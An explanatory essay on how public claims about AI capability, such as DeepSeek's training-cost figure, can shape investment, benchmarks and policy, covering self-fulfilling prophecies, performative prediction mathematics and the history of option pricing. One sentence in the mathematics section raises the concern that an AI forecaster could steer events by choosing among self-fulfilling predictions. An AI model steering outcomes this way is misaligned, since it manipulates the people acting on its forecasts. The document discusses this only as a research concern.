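# How public claims about AI capability affect AI research, benchmarks and safety priorities

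## What a capability claim is and how it could change what it describes

A capability claim is a public statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do now, or will be able to do by some date. Companies, researchers, governments and critics all make such claims. People who believe a claim may act on it by investing in AI, taking up AI research or passing laws. Their actions may help bring about what the claim described, or help prevent it.

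In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its language model V3 performed about as well as the leading American models and had cost $5.576 million to train. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the low cost became world news. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost about $600 billion of its market value in a day, and President Trump called the episode a "wake-up call" for American industry. *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to bring some releases forward, and that Meta reportedly set up four teams of engineers to find out how DeepSeek had done it.

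The $5.576 million covered less than many people supposed. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours of chip time used in the training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said that the total left out earlier research and trial runs. About 96% of it went on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted the figure as the cost of one model but objected to comparing it with the billions that American companies spend in total. He heads Anthropic, a rival of DeepSeek, so he had reason to play the news down, but DeepSeek's own wording supports him on this point. The figure had been public for about a month before share prices moved. Investors reacted to what they came to think it meant, and a claim can affect events only through how people interpret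 it.

### Four forms of claim

A claim that an AI system has a capability goes beyond the successes testers have observed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Testers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from particular successes and failures. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) therefore separates a capability claim from a demonstrated capability, which requires a tester to fix the conditions, define success, and record where the system fails.

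Capability claims come as demonstrations, benchmark scores, forecasts and warnings. A demonstration shows a system doing a task, in a video or in a product that the public can try. Most come from companies, which gain customers, investors and press coverage from them. Demonstrations are vivid, but they don't show whether the system succeeds reliably, because the demonstrator usually picks the occasion. They can also impress people for reasons other than the system's ability. Amodei suspects that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning as it worked, which was a choice about the interface.

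A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and V3 got 88.5% of them right. Developers publish scores to show that their product is ahead of its rivals, and academics publish them to show that a method works. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is an inference and not a direct measurement, because reading it as evidence of a capability depends on a prior theory of what being capable means. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes a typical error in which a model does well on MMLU and its makers announce that it understands language. She calls any capability claim without proper empirical or theoretical support "AI hype". She also recounts that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition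 benchmark, to get a better number for its marketing.

Forecasts of AI capability come from professional forecasters, surveys of researchers, and the heads of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), and they differ widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some lab leaders expected artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Part of the gap comes from the different definitions. Part may come from financial interest, since a lab leader who predicts a breakthrough soon gives investors a reason to invest now. But lab leaders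 also see unreleased models that the surveyed researchers do not, so the gap could also reflect better information.

A warning is a claim that an AI system can do, or will be able to do, something dangerous. Safety researchers, critics, officials and lab leaders all issue warnings, and they can gain authority, research funds, or rules that burden a competitor by doing so. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes how "doomsday" predictions steer funding and policy priorities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Amodei used the DeepSeek episode to warn that China might match the United States in powerful AI, and to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Those limits would also hold back his company's Chinese rivals, so his argument should be checked carefully, though this doesn't make it false.

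Speakers' interests can matter even when the speakers are honest. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, imagines several homeopaths who dispense equally useless remedies with no intent to deceive. The most enthusiastic ones inspire the most confidence, which makes their patients feel better, and over time they thrive while their cautious colleagues go out of business. Fundraising for AI may select founders in a similar way. Those with the boldest sincere beliefs would raise the most money, and the public would then hear more from them than from anyone else.

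### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) named the process in which a false belief about a situation leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. In his example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, which is sound, cannot pay its debts. Depositors hurry to take out their savings, the queue frightens others into joining it, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Whoever started the rumour can then, in Merton's words, "cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right". In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

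Merton's condition that the belief be false at the start is hard to apply to AI, because when someone forecasts in 2025 what AI will do in 2030, there is often no settled fact yet that could make the forecast false. Biggs ran into the same difficulty in deciding whether crowds that fight back after the police attack them were violent to begin with, and he speaks of "false or arbitrary" beliefs instead. For AI it is simplest to drop the condition. A self-fulfilling prophecy is then a prediction that comes true partly because people believed it and acted on it, and a self-defeating prophecy is one that fails because people believed it and acted on it. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misread the process and think that their belief merely reflected the facts. This condition can also be dropped, because a lab may know that its ambitious date will attract the staff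 it needs to meet that date, and the date will still attract them.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, statistical software gives a patient a high chance of dying, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the second, software predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted soon after discharge, the staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays at home.

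Both are cases of performativity, in which a theory, forecast or description changes what it describes. Performativity also includes cases where a description changes its object without becoming any truer or falser. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) traces the idea in economics to the sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie, and notes that MacKenzie distinguished grades of strength. The paper applies the idea to AI, arguing that people's reactions to the technology will depend on how they interpret it as well as on what it does.

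Beliefs can't change everything they describe, though. Merton remarked that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. AI is partly like the bank and partly like the comet, because its funding depends on what people believe but whether a given training method works does not. Biggs describes an experiment on a music website that is consistent with this. The researchers reversed the popularity ranking shown to users, so the most downloaded songs appeared to be the least downloaded. Bad songs gained and good ones lost, but over time the very best songs climbed back up.

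### Three routes from claim to outcome

A capability claim can most obviously help bring about what it describes by attracting money and talent. When a company announces an ability, or a date for one, investors who expect profits supply capital, and researchers change field or employer. The extra chips and people make the ability more likely to arrive. According to Thais, private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and talk of general intelligence helped increase the number of start-ups pursuing it. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting models built on trends in computing power increasingly shape expectations and investment. Investment then creates pressure to deliver. *The Stories We Govern By* uses the researchers Bareis and Katzenbach's idea of a "lock-in" effect, in which investments require returns and promises have to be kept.

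The weakest step on this route is from money to ability. Elon Musk called self-driving "almost...a solved problem" in 2015 but, as Thais recounts, repeatedly had to walk back or qualify such statements in the following years, despite heavy investment. Spending can also fail to change in the way a claim suggests. DeepSeek's figure suggested that AI would need fewer chips, yet Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that demand for AI chips did not decline over the next eighteen months. Amodei had expected this, arguing that companies put any savings into training a better model because it is worth so much to them.

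Claims can also influence AI development through the choice of tests. When a lab advertises a benchmark score, its rivals want to beat it and put effort into whatever the benchmark covers. This improves real ability if the benchmark tracks a useful skill, but otherwise does little beyond raising scores. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems cluster near the top mark, and that test questions have turned up in developers' training data. So a claim that AI will soon master a test has a good chance of coming true, but how much that shows about the underlying capability depends on the test.

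Claims can also change what they describe through fear and policy, in opposite directions. A warning may prompt precautions that prevent the predicted harm, as the hospital's flag prompted follow-up care, or it may start a race. Merton described two nations that each believe war is inevitable, answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and end up in the war they feared. Biggs adds that even careful people can get drawn in, because if being wrongly passive would be far worse than being wrongly aggressive, it is rational to act without waiting for the evidence. The reactions to DeepSeek leaned towards a race. Trump wanted industry to concentrate on winning, Altman wanted to release sooner, and Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips.

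### Causing and foreseeing

Suppose a lab head forecasts that AI will write most new software within two years, and the forecast comes true. The forecast may have attracted the money that made this happen, or the lab head may have seen an unreleased model and described where things were already going. Both cases would look the same to people outside the lab.

Let *p* be the probability that AI reaches some ability by a given date when someone has publicly claimed that it will, and *q* the probability if nobody had made the claim. The claim is self-fulfilling to the extent that *p* is greater than *q*, and self-defeating to the extent that *p* is smaller. If the two are equal, the claim was at best an accurate forecast. Only one of these two situations ever occurs, so any study of capability claims depends on how well it estimates what would have happened in the other, the counterfactual.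 The fall in Nvidia's shares is a small example of the problem. Taboga calls the price changes around R1's release "not estimates of causal effects", because companies were also publishing their earnings in those days.

Merton's own example, the bank run, looks weaker when historians ask whether the banks would have failed anyway. Biggs reviews research on American banks in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, in which the banks that failed already differed fundamentally from those that survived. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but Biggs finds little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. Depositors seem mostly to have run on banks that were already weak.

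Warnings raise the same problem in reverse. If a warning leads to precautions and the disaster never comes, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Likewise, whenever follow-up care keeps a patient at home, the hospital software's prediction for that patient is counted as wrong.

Biggs also separates the question of whether a belief can fulfil itself from the question of whether this happens often enough outside the laboratory to matter. When experimenters convinced teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had special promise, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on intelligence tests. In ordinary classrooms, however, teachers' expectations mostly match how pupils have already performed, which leaves fewer mistaken beliefs to come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a similar effect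 with AI. People made the same kind of choice over five rounds while an AI system predicted what they would choose. The system's prediction rule never changed, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to it. The experiment shows that predictions can make themselves more accurate, at least over a few minutes and with low stakes, but it did not measure how often claims about AI do so in public life.

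Other kinds of evidence have other gaps. A mathematical model can show under what conditions a forecast would change its own outcome, but not whether those conditions hold anywhere. Historical records show who believed what and where the money went, but not what would have happened without the claim. With observational data, such as publication counts, surveys and market prices, researchers can compare many cases and adjust for other causes they have measured, but not for those they have missed. Experiments provide a real counterfactual because researchers randomly choose who hears the claim, but they are usually small and short. Case reports can trace a single decision to the claim that prompted it, but they often rely on the word of the people who made the decision, who may not know what they would have done otherwise.

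## Mathematical models of forecasts that alter their own outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the result the forecaster was trying to predict, according to *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the mathematics of such forecasts (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

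Forecasters may not be able to solve this problem by correcting for people's reactions. If a forecaster expects that publishing a figure of 5% growth will push growth down to 4%, she can publish 4% instead, but people will react differently to 4%, so the corrected figure needs correcting too. Morgenstern illustrated this regress with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. Holmes can ride to Dover, where Moriarty will try to catch him, or get off earlier, but Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on without end. If Morgenstern was right, nobody could publish an accurate forecast of AI progress that people took seriously enough to act on.

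### The fixed-point argument

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote a paper on forecasts that affect market prices, and Herbert Simon wrote one on elections, where a published poll can win votes for the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them. They asked when a public forecast can change events and still come true.

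Let *f* be the published probability of an event, and let *R*(*f*) be the event's actual probability once people have reacted to *f*. The forecast is correct if *f* = *R*(*f*), that is, if *f* is a fixed point of *R*.

A graph of *R* shows why at least one forecast must equal the chance it produces if *R* is continuous. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the resulting chance, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on or above this diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at least once, and the forecast comes true wherever they meet.

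The argument requires only that the result stay within fixed limits, as a probability always does, and that *R* be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Morgenstern's regress of corrections is real, but it doesn't rule out a forecast at which the corrections could stop.

### Three worked cases

Suppose that the chance of some AI breakthrough within five years is 0.2 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast *f* raises it to 0.2 + 0.5*f* because investors and researchers respond. Solving *f* = 0.2 + 0.5*f* gives *f* = 0.4, so a published forecast of 0.4 is exactly right, but it also doubles the chance of the breakthrough. A forecaster who understood the technology perfectly but ignored the effect of publishing would publish 0.2, which would raise the chance to 0.3 and make her forecast too low.

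An accident might have a probability of 0.5 if nobody warns of it, and 0.5 − 0.5*f* if someone publishes a forecast of *f*, because labs then take more care. A forecast of 1/3 would be accurate, since publishing it makes the probability 1/3. A safety researcher who publishes 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.25, so if she issued many such warnings, accidents would happen half as often as she forecast. Critics could then call her an alarmist, although 0.5 was correct for a world without her warnings and the warnings had halved the danger.

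Officials often act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is low. A threshold can make every possible published forecast wrong. Suppose the chance of an AI accident is 0.4, and officials will cut it to 0.05 only if the published forecast is at least 0.3. Any forecast below 0.3 is too low, because the chance stays at 0.4. Any forecast of 0.3 or more is too high, because the chance falls to 0.05. On a graph of the actual chance against the forecast, the line drops from 0.4 to 0.05 without meeting the diagonal, where the two would be equal.

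A forecaster who faces many situations of this kind can still be right on average by varying her forecast. If she publishes a figure just above 0.3 in a share *w* of cases and just below 0.3 in the rest, the average accident rate is 0.05*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*). When *w* is 2/7 (about 29%), this rate is 0.3, which matches her average forecast.

This is a weak kind of accuracy. Accidents follow 5% of the forecasts just above 0.3 and 40% of those just below. Someone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest percentage point will group the two together and find no fault with them. The forecaster is also, in effect, choosing at random which situations the officials make safe.

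*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes a different solution to what it calls the "prophet's dilemma". Its example is policymakers who order social distancing if the Covid-19 forecast is bad enough. The forecaster gives a separate forecast for each action the policymakers could take. In the accident case, these would be 0.4 if officials do nothing and 0.05 if they step in, and both stay correct whatever the officials decide. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the officials' decision. In the breakthrough case, thousands of investors and researchers make their own decisions, and nobody could write a forecast for every combination of them.

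A step can also produce more than one correct forecast. Suppose investors fund a technology only if its forecast chance of success is at least 0.5, and the chance is 0.7 with their money and 0.2 without it. A published forecast of 0.2 would then be correct, and so would one of 0.7. A forecaster can't choose between the two from knowledge of the technology alone. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018) recounts how economists met this problem in the 1970s, when they applied fixed-point reasoning to models of economies that change over time and found several sets of correct expectations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the concern that an AI system could choose among correct forecasts for us. If traders act on a model's stock forecasts and the model takes this into account, it could predict a fall that happens only because traders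 sell in response.

### How far the theorem reaches

Some critics doubt that the 1954 theorem applies to much of real life. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports their view that smooth reactions poorly describe how societies behave, and Henshel concluded in 1995 that the theorem rarely applies. A single regulator with one cut-off produces a jump, but thousands of investors with their own cut-offs produce something close to a smooth curve because each moves the total only a little, unless they copy one another as depositors do in a bank run. So the theorem probably describes how claims attract money better than how they trigger regulation.

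Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a general model of markets under uncertainty to show that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This can happen even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know all of *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the breakthrough case, the forecaster must know both the 0.2 and the 0.5, and the 0.5 depends on the audience rather than on AI.

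Palacio-Vera's own model is less demanding. Its people revise their expectations after each mistake and are either "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, or "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and trusts the forecaster fully, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because the audience makes it true. In that case her credibility matters more than her knowledge. An investment boom, in which investors buy because they expect others to buy, looks more like the all-tracker case.

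### Performative prediction

A forecaster who doesn't know *R* can publish a number, see what happens and revise, which may or may not lead to a correct forecast. The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem to be about a series of corrections that closes in on some value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, whether or not revision would reach it.

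The table shows what happens when a forecaster publishes a number, observes the resulting chance, and publishes that chance as the next forecast. The last row adds a new case in which people overcorrect in response to a warning.

| Response to forecast *f* | Forecasts in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5*f* (breakthrough) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 | settles at 0.4 |
| 0.5 − 0.5*f* (accident) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 | settles at 1/3 |
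| 0.4 below 0.3, otherwise 0.05 (officials) | 0.4, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 | never settles |
| 0.9 − 1.5*f*, but never below 0 (overreaction) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.45, 0.225 | swings ever wider, though 0.36 would come true |

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) worked out a general condition under which revision settles, in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*. They had in mind machine-learning models that companies retrain on fresh data, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. If the bank charges high interest to people with a high predicted risk, it makes them more likely to default. Their theory centers on the distribution map, a function that assigns to each predictive model the probability distribution of the data that will result from using it. *R* is a very simple distribution map, in which the "model" is one published number and the data record whether one event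 happens.

"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two ways for a model to be good. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

In the breakthrough example, the stable forecast does not have the lowest average squared error. A forecast's squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the breakthrough arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The stable forecast of 0.4 has an average squared error of 0.24. Publishing a forecast of 0 leaves the chance of a breakthrough at 0.2 and gives an average squared error of 0.20, the lowest possible. The forecast of 0 is false, but publishing it keeps the breakthrough unlikely,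 and unlikely events are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster does best by exaggerating. A coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. The chance of heads is 60% if the forecast is 50%, and it rises by one percentage point for every five points the forecast goes above 50%. The stable forecast is 62.5%. The optimal forecast is about 66.7%, although the coin will then land heads only about 63.3% of the time. The higher forecast does better because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

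Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways to reduce error learning and steering. A forecaster learns by fitting the world as it is, and steers by changing the world so that her forecasts fit it better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a forecaster sees there never contradict her forecasts. Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, checking stability takes only data produced by the model in use, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would have done if people had used it instead, which nobody observes.

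Revision is certain to settle if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the distribution map, a limit on how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. *γ* measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model, and *β* measures how strongly the slope of the error curve reacts to changes in the data or the model. For a single number scored by squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that the outcome must move by less than the forecast did. In the first two rows of the table it moves half as much, so every revision halves the remaining error. In the last row it moves one and a half times as much. With the officials' cut-off, no finite *ε* exists, because even the smallest change across 0.3 moves the chance by 35 points. When the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models are also close together, so a forecaster with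 little influence adds little error by ignoring the difference.

### Why a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster only observed

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other number she uses. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that calibrated forecasts can always be found efficiently, however people respond to them. Unlike the 1954 theorem, his doesn't assume that responses change continuously with the forecast, so it also covers officials who act only when a forecast passes a cut-off. His theorem allows forecasts to be partly random.

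One method works round by round. Before publishing, the forecaster takes each candidate number and adds up her past errors, giving more weight to similar cases in which she published a similar number. She then publishes the candidate for which these weighted errors cancel out. If there is none, she publishes 0 or 1. After many rounds she stops learning, and for each new case she picks at random one of the rules she used earlier. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it. A hospital or a school district has thousands of similar cases to learn from. Forecasters of AI milestones have far fewer, because each milestone is reached only once, so this guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest for them.

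Perdomo also showed that forecasts can be right on average and still be worthless. In his example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and one point below if it is more. No single forecast can match the true chance, but a forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number is right on average. The event then happens about half the time, whichever number she publishes, so her forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. Her average squared error is about 0.25, roughly the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time and give an error of 0.01.

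Outsiders can't tell from a lab head's forecasting record, however long and well calibrated, how much the forecasts influenced events. Suppose two people each forecast a hundred comparable breakthroughs at 40%. For the first, the chance of each breakthrough is 0.4 whatever anybody says. For the second, it is 0.2 + 0.5*f*, where *f* is the published forecast. About forty breakthroughs arrive in each case, so the two records look the same, although without the forecasts only about twenty would have arrived in the second. Outsiders could tell the two cases apart if the forecasts varied at random, because publishing 0.6 would leave the first forecaster's breakthroughs at 40% and raise the second's to 50%. But people with a reputation to protect don't publish random numbers, so judging them, whether they look prescient or alarmist, requires separate evidence of how much influence their forecasts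 had.

### What the models leave out

The forecasters in these models want to be accurate, and many people who make capability claims want something else. A founder who wants the breakthrough in the first case should publish 1, which raises its chance to 0.7. Perdomo notes that the mathematics can accommodate such aims, because one can replace the penalty for error with a reward for a particular outcome. But a speaker who maximises that reward has no reason to be calibrated. (Which number an honest forecaster should publish is a separate question, for a later section.)

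Exaggeration also changes how people respond to the next claim. The tenth announcement that a breakthrough is near will move investors less if they remember the previous nine, whereas the basic theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. The response also depends on what people take a figure to mean, as the delayed reaction to DeepSeek's training cost showed, and a function like *R* does not account for this.

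The models also treat the size of the response as given, and small differences in it can change the result a great deal. If the chance of the breakthrough is 0.2 + *sf*, where *f* is the forecast and *s* is the size of the response, the forecast that comes true is 0.2/(1 − *s*). This is 0.33 if *s* is 0.4, 0.5 if *s* is 0.6, and 1 if *s* is 0.8. Measuring *s* is hard because people rarely respond to a public forecast alone. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, makes this point about election campaigns, where donors, journalists and party staff respond to polls, debates, internal data and market prices at the same time. To isolate the effect of the prices, researchers would need events that shift them for reasons unrelated to the race, or statistical methods that the field does not yet have.

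A forecaster who is unsure how strongly people will react to a forecast may do best to publish a figure that is wrong on average. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) models a forecaster who knows the state of the economy and a policymaker who knows only the forecast and tries to steer the economy back to a target. If the forecaster knows how strongly the policymaker will react, he can allow for the reaction fully, and his forecasts are right on average. If he doesn't, a forecast that prompts a large reaction also makes the outcome harder to predict. He then reduces his average squared error by publishing figures that vary less with what he knows, which makes them systematically biased.

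Economists usually read biased forecasts as a sign that forecasters are irrational or mind errors in one direction more than the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer feedback from forecasts to outcomes as another possible explanation, though not necessarily the only one, for bias in the inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets American interest rates. Between 1980 and 2019 these forecasts were too high for some long periods and too low for others. In the mid-1980s inflation moved roughly one for one with the forecast, but by the mid-2000s it tended to move the opposite way.

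## Evidence from finance: how an option-pricing formula changed prices

Finance has unusually good records from before and after people began to act on a theory, so researchers can try to measure the response that the mathematical models assume. In 1973 three economists published a theory of what an option should cost. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened that year, and by the later 1970s its prices were close to the theory's. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist MacKenzie (2006) argues that the theory helped to produce those prices as well as describe them.

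### What an option should cost

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to trade an asset at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a given date. A call option is a right to buy, and a put option is a right to sell. Someone who holds a call on a share with a strike price of $100 gains $20 if the share rises to $120, and lets the option lapse if the share falls to $80.

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes worked out how to price a call option, and Robert C. Merton reached the same equation by another route. The theory prices an option using a portfolio of simpler assets that pays exactly what the option pays. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $80 when the option expires, and that borrowing is free. A trader who borrows $40 and buys half a share for $50 has spent $10 of her own money. If the share rises, her half is worth $60, and she has $20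 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, her half is worth $40, and she has nothing left. A call option to buy the share for $100 also pays $20 or nothing, so it should cost $10 too. If it sold for $12, she could sell the option, buy the portfolio and keep $2 whatever happened. Exploiting a price difference like this, at little or no risk, is called arbitrage.

This calculation depends on how far the share price could swing, not on the chance that it will rise. If the share could go to $140 or $60, the same reasoning would give a price of $20.

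The Black-Scholes-Merton formula extends the reasoning to a share price that moves continuously and can take many values, with the trader adjusting her portfolio at every moment. Its inputs are the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, or how much its price swings. Nobody can look up future volatility, but traders can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would produce the option's market price. This is called the implied volatility. Two options on the same share that expire on the same day depend on the same future swings, so if the formula is right they should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. Economists used this as their main test of the model.

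The derivation also assumes an ideal market. According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), Black and Scholes assumed that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow freely at the lowest interest rate, and that short selling (selling borrowed shares) carries no penalty. They also assumed that share prices follow a "lognormal random walk", in which percentage changes are random and very large jumps are almost impossible. MacKenzie calls the assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Commissions were high, and American rules stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit.

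### How the Chicago exchange used the formula

Options had a bad reputation when the exchange opened. Illinois, its home state, had outlawed them in 1874, and many people saw them as bets on share prices. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that economics helped restore their legitimacy. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, told MacKenzie that the formula had turned a question about gambling into one about efficient pricing. "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options," he said. Rissman was giving his own judgement a quarter of a century later, so this is modest evidence that the formula changed regulators' minds.

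The exchange opened with call options on sixteen stocks. Within ten years, according to Cox and Rubinstein (1985), there were options on nearly four hundred, and they often covered more shares than were traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The formula may have contributed to this growth by making sellers more confident. Earlier waves of options trading had usually died away, arguably because options cost so much that buyers seldom made a profit. Sellers who could calculate a fair price and knew how to protect themselves with a matching portfolio could afford to charge less.

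Black sold printed sheets of theoretical prices to traders, who used them to find options that were cheap or expensive compared with others on the same share. Suppose one option had an implied volatility of 25% and another on the same share had 35%. A trader would buy the first and sell the second, a practice known as spreading. Buying raised the lower price and selling reduced the higher one, so the implied volatilities moved closer together. Spreading therefore reduced the differences that economists measured when they tested the model.

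Regulators also built the formula into their rules. They let market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell at any time, hold shares bought entirely with borrowed money, as long as the holding was close to the amount the model prescribed for offsetting the risk of their options. MacKenzie calls this "a delightfully direct loop of performativity", because the model helped make one of its own assumptions true.

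### How close prices came to the model

Black and Scholes tested their formula on the small New York options market that preceded the Chicago exchange, using one broker's diaries of the contracts he had written. Prices matched the formula only approximately, and sellers generally got higher prices than it implied. Scholes's student Dan Galai then found that early Chicago prices were further from the formula than New York's had been. By the second half of the 1970s, MacKenzie writes, the differences between Chicago prices and the formula had shrunk to "the point of economic insignificance".

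The Black-Scholes model did not fit market prices perfectly, even where the differences were economically insignificant. In *All That's Wrong with the Black-Scholes Model*, sent to his newsletter subscribers in February 1976, Black (1976) wrote that an option's calculated value rarely equalled its market price exactly. Rubinstein, who studied trades on the Chicago exchange between August 1976 and August 1978, found statistically significant departures from the model. Calls close to expiry with strike prices above the share price cost more than the model implied, relative to other calls. Other biases reversed direction after long periods, and no existing model could explain why. MacKenzie still judges the fit good by the standards of social science.

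Even the market price was hard to determine. Rubinstein found calls on Polaroid trading at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share stayed at $37.50. He averaged such prices and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when he thought special circumstances distorted them. MacKenzie considers these choices sensible, but they make the measured fit depend partly on a view of how a market normally works.

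Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, measured how expensive options were by comparing implied volatility with the actual volatility of share prices. For McDonald's, one of the original sixteen stocks, the gap averaged 16.2% before the exchange opened and 1.2% afterwards. He also estimated that a stock with a volatility of 30% would have had an implied volatility of 54% in the 1870s and 36% in 2001–2004. Options had become much cheaper, and their prices had moved closer to the formula's.

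### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

MacKenzie uses the history of options to distinguish several grades of performativity. Each requires more evidence than the one before, except that the last two are alternatives to each other.

| Grade | What it requires | Example from economics |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People outside universities use the theory | Game theory in American auctions of radio frequencies, which some critics think would have turned out much the same without it |
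| Effective | Using the theory changes what happens | The formula helps options lose their reputation as gambling |
| "Barnesian" | Using the theory makes the world fit it better | Spreading pulls Chicago prices towards the formula |
| Counterperformativity | Using the theory makes the world fit it less well | Portfolio insurance, if it helped to cause the 1987 crash |

He named the Barnesian grade after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied social facts that exist because people treat them as facts. For example, Robin Hood is an outlaw if a king declares him one, and a piece of paper is money if everyone accepts it as payment.

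Barnesian performativity is close to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but MacKenzie avoided the older term because he didn't want to suggest that the formula was an arbitrary or mistaken belief, like the depositors' belief about their bank. He also thought that "prophecy" puts too much weight on what people believe. A trader who used a price sheet could move prices towards the formula while doubting it, or without knowing it existed.

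MacKenzie tests for Barnesian performativity by comparing prices and market conditions before and after people adopted a theory. A shift towards the theory suggests performativity but doesn't prove it.

### The 1987 crash

On 19 October 1987 the Standard and Poor's 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 20%. Futures on the index, which are contracts to trade it later at a price fixed now, fell 29%. If prices had followed the random walk that the formula assumes, the chance of the fall in futures would have been about 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>, according to the economists Jackwerth and Rubinstein, whom MacKenzie cites.

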